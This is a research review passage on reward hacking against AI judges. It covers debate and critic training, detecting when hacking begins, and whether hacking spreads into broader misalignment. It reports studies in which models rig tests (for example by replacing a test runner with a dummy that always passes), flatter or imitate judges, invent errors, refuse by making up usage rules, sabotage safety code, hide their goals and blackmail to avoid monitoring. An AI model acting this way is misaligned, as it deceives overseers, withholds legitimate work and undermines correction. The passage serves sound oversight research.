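Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and estimates when hacking began, without seeing the bonus or the clean score. It found the start in all six hacked runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined answers one step at a time missed three of the six. Wang and colleagues say this is because a single answer can look fine, and the trick shows only when later answers are compared with earlier ones. Each run had only one planted fault with a simple form, so the agent's task was easier than finding an unknown fault in an ordinary judge.

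Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric, relative to their probability with it. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the policy highest. The training reward peaked at or near the end of each run, whether or not quality had already fallen.

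### How few human judgements might be enough

In the worked example, an expert who could recognise every wrong answer would need to read few answers to notice the decline. Suppose the expert checks 100 answers every 50 steps. About 91 would be correct at step 50, 90 at step 100 and 80 at step 150. The third check would probably reveal the decline, and the developer could go back to the copy of the model saved at step 100. Checking these 300 answers would take 25 hours at five minutes each. By step 150, the AI judge would have graded 76,800 answers, at 512 per step.

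Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, turn this into a training method. They train against an AI judge until true quality starts to fall, then stop, collect expert feedback on the policy's latest answers, update the judge and continue. In one version they check for the decline every 50 steps with about 100 expert judgements. They stop promptly because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

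They tried it on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. For comparison, they also trained each model with the expert scoring every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements, and treated the gain as the most that training could achieve.

Rewriting the judge's instructions based on the feedback recovered up to 35% of that gain with 30 to 50 times fewer judgements, but for Haiku this was no better than using the judge with its original instructions. Fine-tuning the judge every few hundred steps on the expert's written assessments recovered the whole gain for Haiku with a tenth of the judgements. For Qwen3-8B it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with a third as many.

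A reward model trained on the expert's numerical scores without the written reasons was fooled within 200 steps after every update, even though it had as many examples as the most successful version. This suggests that raters should explain their verdicts, though explanations take longer to write. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 judgements would take 2,500 hours, a little over one working year, and 100,000 would take more than 12 working years. A large developer could easily afford that, so on tasks like these, cost is a weak reason to leave people out altogether.

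Theory also suggests that the first judgements are worth the most. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, the gain from M comparisons is at most about

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence and p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The reason is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of a thousand draws is not much better than the best of a hundred. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, fitted the predicted curve closely.

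If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, 3,000 comparisons would support about 80% of the gain that 300,000 would. Doubling the gain from 3,000 would take about 81 trillion. Under the formula, K should also grow only with the logarithm of M, so a few thousand human comparisons justify only a short run, even if the developer has computers free for longer.

The proof assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing which answers will matter. Refreshing the judge breaks this assumption, because the expert reads what the policy is writing now. Gao and colleagues estimated from their own formula that if the policy travels the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by βd log k, so each doubling of k adds about 0.69βd. They assumed that every new reward model is as good as the first, and nobody has shown how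 long that holds as the policy improves.

All these estimates depend on an expert who can tell good answers from bad. If the persuasive answers in the worked example fooled the expert as often as they fooled the judge, the three checks would show approval rising from 78 to 81 to 84, and the developer would continue. Ye and Benton's expert was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus, so they did not test whether people give equally useful feedback. They also ran each method only once or twice.

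A policy trained against a weak judge can also fool a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then trained policies against the small judges and had the large one grade the results. Policies soon exploited the small judges that gave a score without reasoning first, and the large judge's scores fell. With small judges that reasoned first, the large judge's scores kept rising, but the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that forbade it and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. The large judge rewarded this, and so did GPT-4.1, which preferred one such policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers.

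## Whether an opponent keeps the judge from being fooled

In debate training, a critic does the kind of reading that exposed the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In 2026 two groups trained a proposer and a critic together against a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems, where they could check the judge's verdicts against known answers. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge went much longer without being fooled when it had the critic than when it judged alone. In the other group's experiment, the critic itself fooled the judge, but the proposer still got better at mathematics.

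### Google DeepMind's result

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the AIME contest and set aside half of the problems for validation. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same family. In the baseline runs, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the debate runs, it also read a criticism of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward for going over the limit. One further run rewarded the policy for matching the known answer, to show roughly how much it could gain from an exact signal. No other run used the known answers for training.

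To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the right answers the judge accepted, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it accepted and FN the right answers it rejected. A value of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and a negative value means the judge favours wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this number during training as reward hacking.

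In the earlier worked example of a judge without a critic, which uses an idealised form of training, accuracy rises exactly as long as the judge's MCC is positive. The MCC is positive when the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong answers taken together. It starts at 0.48, reaches zero at step 69, where accuracy peaks, and falls to −0.19 by step 150.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
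|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). With the judge alone, MCC declined steadily and accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. With the critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than the 2.1 points.

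They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The four debate runs used different word limits or prompts, but their training and peak accuracy looked similar, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

The two methods also learned at different speeds. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. In the worked example, a quarter of the learning rate would move the peak from step 69 to step 276 even with no critic, so some of the stability could be delay. Delay alone wouldn't raise the peak, though. Kenton and colleagues also played earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other, and found that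 both had roughly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. That looks more like a plateau than a slow approach to a later fall. A baseline trained at the reduced rate would show whether delay explains any of the stability.

The critic prevented two problems that appear in the baseline transcripts. The proposer began to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

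In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order while a secretary types them from the top. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although this run had no opponent, and the judge accepted the solution. Under debate, the proposer no longer wrote such comments late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

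### What a critic has to change

Adding a critic to the worked example shows when one helps. Training responds only to differences between the judge's acceptance rates. The first row of the table shows the judge alone, and the other rows show the effect of three invented critics, with everything else unchanged.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Plainly wrong accepted | Persuasive but wrong accepted | Accuracy at step 69 | Accuracy at step 300 | All answers accepted at step 300 |
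|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 98% | 93% | 21% | 94% |
| Finds real flaws | 70% | 20% | 55% | 97% | over 99% | 70% |
| Costs every answer 30 points | 50% | 0% | 68% | 93% | 21% | 64% |
| Attacks everything, sometimes with substance | 30% | 5% | 20% | 89% | over 99% | 30% |

The critic that finds real flaws sometimes lowers the reward for correct answers, but it lowers the reward for persuasive wrong answers far more. The odds of a persuasive wrong answer over a correct one now shrink by 1.5% per step instead of growing by 1.8%. If a critic instead lowers the reward for every answer by 30 points, the policy passes through the same mixtures of answers as before and still ends up wrong four times in five, though a developer who saw approval drop from 94% to 64% might mistakenly conclude that the critic was preventing wrong answers.

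With the last critic, which is unfair to the proposer, the judge rejects 70% of right answers. The proposer's accuracy still climbs above 99%, because the judge rejects wrong answers even more often. By step 300, almost all the answers are right and the judge rejects most of them, so its verdicts match the truth only 30% of the time, down from 56% at the start. The judge's agreement with the truth can therefore fall while the proposer improves.

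### The critic that fooled the judge

The other group's experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, looks much like this last case. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of a standard mathematics collection. The researchers compared a judge alone, a reward based on known answers, and two forms of debate. In the shorter debate the critic spoke once, and in the longer one the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

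The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate led to a final accuracy between those from training with the judge alone and training with the known answers, as the researchers had predicted. With Qwen3-30B itself as judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer debate with the weak judge, however, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debate, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

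The researchers regard their accuracy results as only early, tentative evidence. Each curve came from a single random seed, they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the judge alone, and they had no run with a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of these problems, and that limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens weakened it artificially. They tried to avoid both issues by using harder problems and more capable models. But starting with most answers right may also have protected the other group's proposer, which had less accuracy to lose.

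Google DeepMind's critic showed the same tendency. In their summary for general readers, Kenton and colleagues describe a critic that used bold type and capital letters and demanded a verdict against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The word limit on the text the judge could read kept this in check, though the critic could reason privately at any length. With a limit of 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though accuracy stayed stable. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way whether it was instructed to be an honest broker or to make the strongest case against the solution.

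Some of what the critic learned was useful. It often pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, and the judge found those criticisms convincing. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The limit kept the critic near the second row of the table, where it hurt wrong answers more than right ones.

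With length limits, the critic is still rewarded for a verdict against the proposer. The other group suggests a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. It also suggests having both sides make their final statements at once. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic instead proposes one specific way the answer may fail, such as a test case, and earns reward only if an outside validator confirms the failure. Writing in capital letters therefore earns it nothing. This method needs a validator that can reliably settle one narrow claim, which is easier than judging the whole answer but still not possible for every kind of work.

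### Weaker judges and debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weakened judge failed fastest when it worked alone. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a third turn, in which the proposer answered the critic, slowed it further. With that third turn, the weakened judge produced nearly the same validation accuracy as the ordinary judge with only a critic. The third turn had not helped the ordinary judge, which was already staying reliable.

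The numerical results are more encouraging than the transcripts. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. It was most often right when it caught a copying mistake. In the third turn, the proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had heard both sides. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative positive update for longer debates, but concede that neither side learned the behaviour they had hoped for.

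They also tested whether training would undo bad intentions written into the prompts. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide one subtle error that changed the final answer. Accuracy started much lower than with ordinary prompts but recovered to about the same peak, with or without a critic. The ordinary judge was again better protected with a critic than without one. By the end, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because giving the right answer was an easier way to win.

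With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to push for the wrong verdict in every case. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak, but the critic kept making up arithmetic errors throughout, and the judge kept believing it. This fits the way the critic is rewarded. Defending wrong solutions lowers its reward, so training removes that behavior, but attacking correct solutions often raises its reward.

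Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test. A prompt can openly conflict with the reward, and the model loses nothing when it stops following the prompt. An aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove, and they leave that question for future work.

Another experiment shows that the judge's limits also hold the critic back. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

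They also tried alternatives to debate that used less compute. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it judge each one alone, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. In early runs, debates that could end in a draw did no better than the judge alone.

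### Whether the critic needs training

Debate takes more compute than a single judge, partly because the critic is trained too. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two roles have to learn together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found nearly the opposite with a method that involves no training.

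Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selection. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, and a weaker open model scored every exchange. Choosing the best of n random solutions then stands in for n-fold pressure to please the judge. If a solution's score ranks r-th from the bottom among 50, the chance of choosing it is

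(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected, and with n = 10 the top-ranked one has about an 18% chance. The critic's criticisms are selected in the same way, except that selection favours those that lower the judge's score most. This cost roughly $500 per question, mainly for generating the text.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score while accuracy fell. Adding one criticism per solution removed the problem, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On visual logic puzzles, selection by the judge alone added about 20 points, and the reply helped there too. On formal proofs in the language Lean, the critic reduced judge hacking, but the reply lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate. In all three areas, selecting for stronger criticisms made almost no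 difference to accuracy.

A follow-up in the comments reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary criticisms of the same solution helped a great deal. Picking out the most damaging criticism added little, except on programming problems when there was a reply.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Selection can only pick from solutions that the original model would write, so the critic never faces a trick like imitating the judge, which appeared in almost every answer late in Google DeepMind's baseline run. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and that its questions may have been too easy for the proposer to reach that point. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of earlier and later versions also suggests that their critic stopped improving after roughly the first quarter of training.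 The critic may only need to keep up with the proposer.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how a selected criticism can win with wrong arithmetic. A program used a formula for the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a centre point with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. An ordinary critic also calculated 6 and wrongly concluded that the formula held there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critic said that the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach a neighbour and then, on average, four more to reach the other. The program was wrong, but so was the strongest critic's arithmetic, and a critic could use equally confident arithmetic against a correct program.

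Training can also fail to find the strategies that are best in theory. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions for up to 100 rounds, using a more elaborate form of debate. One player splits a claim into smaller claims, another estimates the probability that each is true, and the first then picks which one to examine next. Theorists designed this game so that honest play wins at equilibrium, but the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain this, though results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that training will reach an equilibrium just because one exists.

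### When a weak judge can use a critic

A critic can help only if the judge makes good use of what it hears. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training. They had five weaker judges grade stronger models' solutions after hearing either the proposer alone or the proposer and a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. A judge that always agreed with a lone proposer would have had an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

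The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings, although a simpler prompt halved one of these gains to 7.3 points. In the other two it made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped under two conditions:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in every pairing.
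- The judge checked the critic's claims for itself. One judge that didn't benefit had checked solutions in 67% to 82% of the cases it got right without a critic, and in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarising the argument.

In one success, a program accepted requests for a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge approved the program after retracing the sample cases. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total of 3. The judge worked through that small case and changed its verdict. In one failure, a critic correctly said that a program broke when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and approved the program with high confidence.

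In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right ones it rejected roughly unchanged. That helps, but it would be too small a change to prevent the failure in the worked example. If the critic made the judge accept persuasive wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and affected nothing else, accuracy would still fall to 50%, somewhere between steps 380 and 510 instead of at step 227. This estimate is rough because the solutions were produced without any training against the judge.

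A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics, where the gains were smaller. The usual baseline was a proposer that argues at length for its solution, which tends to persuade the judge. Ordinary training with an AI judge is closer to having the judge read only the solution. Compared with that baseline, a single criticism raised the score of the strongest mathematics pairing from 0.641 to 0.709, while the other two pairings did not improve.

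The judges also followed the critic when it was wrong. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were largely "rubber stamping" a better classifier. Training would reward the critic for exploiting the judges' trust.

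Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer. Training with opposed rewards discourages such agreement. Julian Michael, who studies debate, objected that this was a scaffolded grader and no longer an adversarial debate. He also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate because debate makes judges' verdicts more balanced. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure on which random guessing scores zero, whatever its bias, and the gains remained. They acknowledged that they had not yet tested the adversarial game under training.

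They also found that rounds of argument after the first criticism made no difference to the verdicts. Earlier work also suggests that an opponent helps the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, whereas training a single adviser to persuade the judge didn't raise it. Debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, and their skills also worked on a judge they had not trained against.

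But the debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Across training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after hearing two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% after hearing a single adviser. Most of the benefit came from having evidence for both answers, which matters less when the judge can read everything itself, as it can with a mathematics solution.

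Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023, in which debaters based on Claude 2 argued for each answer without seeing the opponent's case. It trained the judge on the known answers at the same time. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, while a judge that read no arguments stayed near 67%. Accuracy did not clearly rise with the strength of the debaters, so the gain probably came from training the judge rather than from better arguments.

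### What known answers can and cannot show

Researchers can see when a judge fails on mathematics because they can count the wrong answers it accepts. Arcadia Alignment considers a gain on tasks with clear answers a minimum requirement, since a method that can't help there almost certainly won't help on tasks without them. Google DeepMind's result meets that requirement on one kind of task, but it is less informative about essays, research plans or long coding projects, where developers would need debate most.

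Some features of mathematics probably make debate look worse than it is. Google DeepMind's judge rules only on the final answer. If the critic exposes a faulty step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right, which is much harder than confirming the fault. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues often saw models reach correct answers through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems from the preceding few months, whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorized. They concluded that mathematics problems graded only on the final answer are a poor test of debate, and proposed grading each step against a rubric.

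Other features probably make debate look better. A short calculation can expose a false claim about a number, but Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on questions of taste or values. Their judge and policy also have similar designs and training, a similarity that may not hold when people supervise a far stronger model.

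Knowing the answers also let them measure accuracy, which is how they discovered that it collapsed without a word limit. A developer without known answers could tell from the rewards that a critic was winning nearly every debate, but not whether a 150-word limit had stopped it from misleading the judge or had only made the misleading less obvious. In the worked example, a developer also can't tell from approval rates which critic is helping.

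When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and validation reward grew far more when the reward came from known answers than when it came from an AI judge. Their explanation is that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill has to fit the particular problem. A small gap usually means that a model has learned something general, and here that was partly how to win over the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that a few problems on which the judge can be fooled might therefore affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

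For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models, then evaluating the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training and treating its verdicts as correct. That would be a practical next experiment. But Liu and colleagues found that a policy trained against a weak judge can fool a stronger one too, so researchers would still have to read a sample of the answers themselves.

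## Whether errors in the reward become aims of the model

The danger argument holds only if a policy that gets worse at mathematics by learning to fool its judge also applies what it learned to tasks unrelated to mathematics.

Suppose a coding agent earns full marks by making its program exit before the tests run. Training on that reward could give the agent a habit of exiting early on similar tasks. It could also teach the agent to look for weaknesses in any grader, whether that grader runs tests or marks essays. Or the agent could acquire an aim, such as avoiding oversight, that it pursues even when nobody is grading.

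| Outcome | On a new task where the old trick fails but another exploit exists | When nothing is graded |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Works honestly, or tries the old trick and stops | Behaves as it did before training |
| General tendency to exploit graders | Searches for the new exploit | Behaves as before, unless it suspects a grader |
| Aim | Exploits the grader or works honestly, whichever helps the aim | Works toward the same end in different settings, even at some cost |

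The last row is the hardest to establish. One act of blackmail in a staged scenario shows that a model is willing to blackmail, but we would have to see it pursue the same end by different means to conclude that it has an aim. Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out an aim either, because a model that has one might behave well if it suspects a test.

### How far the hacking itself spreads

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, comes close to testing the table's middle column. The group built coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models from Alibaba made more use of exploits they had not been trained on only when asked to hack, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. Similar training seems to have taught the Qwen models how to hack and given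 the GPT-OSS models something closer to a tendency to do it.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of exploitable coding task. They never told the models that exploits existed, but both models found them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. When it could not overwrite some tests, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success.

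The trained models also hacked more on tasks unlike those in training, including one where the model could cheat against a chess engine. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, the model could read the file that computed the reward. It rarely did, but when it did, it exploited the file. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a weak drive to use them, which puts the models between the first two rows of the table.

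Other experiments also found that models that learn to hack on some tasks go on to hack on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports hacking on two coding benchmarks the models had not trained on, though less often on the harder one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether a developer can prevent this by first training the model to hold certain rules or values. The experiment gave a smaller GPT-OSS model this character training, then trained it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks. The model still hacked on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

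### From hacking to wider misconduct

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on real Anthropic coding environments with exploitable checks. They first gave the models information about the exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, which are invented articles written to resemble pretraining text. They then rewarded the models as usual, and the models learned to exploit the checks.

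The researchers also tested the models for behavior that training had never rewarded. When they asked one model about its goals, roughly half of its answers contained reasoning about hiding its real goals. When they gave it code for safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with people who had malicious plans.

Three changes to training reduced this misconduct. The first was to prevent the hacking. The second was to make later safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat prompts left the misconduct in place on agent tasks. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer leads to other misconduct. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding forbidden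 cheating also reinforces the other traits of that character. Permitted cheating doesn't suggest bad character, just as bluffing at poker is little evidence of dishonesty.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the exploits in the prompt. They then scored its behaviour in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and one where it could frame a colleague for a violation so that its own trading programme would expand. Misconduct rose as hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. An inoculation prompt kept the scores close to those of the runs without hacking.

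Each of these runs lasted only 24 updates. Human raters could easily have judged the answers from so few updates. Relying on raters limits how long training can run, but that limit would not have prevented the spread, because an exploitable reward and a model that knew the exploit were enough to cause it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, but this did not predict how learning to hack would affect it. After it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct.

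Other attempts found less spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov describe a reproduction by AISI in which models consistently learned to hack, but wider misconduct varied a great deal between runs and averaged about 4% to 12% in the most affected models. Jose and Stastny note that this reproduction also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Yudelson and Ivanov's own models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed before training as well. They also tried to provoke the spread by telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was terrible and evil. The model briefly stopped hacking, then resumed, and its scores on the misconduct tests did not change.

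The choice of models doesn't fully explain this, since Yudelson and Ivanov made both misbehave broadly by fine-tuning them on examples of bad conduct. They suggest that training on many different exploits may teach a model separate tricks, while training on a few that always work may teach it that it is a cheater. They also think synthetic documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, and they acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

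The experiments also differed in how the models learned of the exploits. Wider misconduct appeared only where the researchers had described the exploits to the models beforehand, in prompts or documents, and not where the models found them themselves. The models and tasks differed too, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, ordinary training may be safer than Anthropic's result suggests, though pretraining data increasingly includes text about reward hacking.

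A model that does well on standard tests may still misbehave in settings that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat examples. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples. GPT-4.1 models that had been inoculated and trained on their own outputs also gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the inoculation prompt. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may have different effects. But Yudelson and Ivanov used mostly standard tests, which could miss misconduct that appears only in settings like those used in training.

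*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a reason why misconduct spreads beyond the trained setting. Soligo et al. could train a model to misbehave in that setting alone, but only by adding a KL penalty. The version that misbehaved more generally fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small changes in the model.

### How a judge's doubts spread

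In most of these experiments, researchers planted the errors by building exploitable tests or collecting bad examples. An AI judge also makes its own errors, and in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance examine which of these carry over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

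The judges' errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model it trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The trained models had memorised particular wrong answers that had been rewarded. The judges' knowledge did not carry over much either. Even training with a grader that had the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

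Rejecting a few correct answers did lead the model to refuse other questions of the same kind. Llama 3.1 had correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 steps, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of the answers it had learned not to give.

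The judge also rated the correct answer highly, giving "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. But Yue and Vance had made the judge strict so that the model would learn to abstain, and at that setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%.

To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With none rejected, Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states. With four rejected it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected it refused 97%. With a more lenient grader, the 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. These questions made up 1.6% of the training set, so a developer who audited 100 random questions would expect to see fewer than two of them.

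The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. The strict judges had changed which questions the models refused, but not how many. Models trained by these judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

Using a majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared the doubt. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. A trained model could also draw a sharper distinction than its judge. One judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones, while the model trained on its verdicts refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

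Checkable rewards can cause a similar loss. On one set of questions, 37% to 39% of right answers were marked wrong because their wording didn't match the answer key, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions of every kind. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers worked about as well as using the answer key in five of six cases, and the model lost only 9% to 11% of the capitals.

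Yue and Vance used small models, short answers and a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. They have not shown that the same thing happens in long, open-ended work. A refusal to name old capitals is a habit rather than an aim, but the experiment shows that a small number of verdicts that all err in the same direction can create a habit covering a whole category.

### Whether models come to want reward

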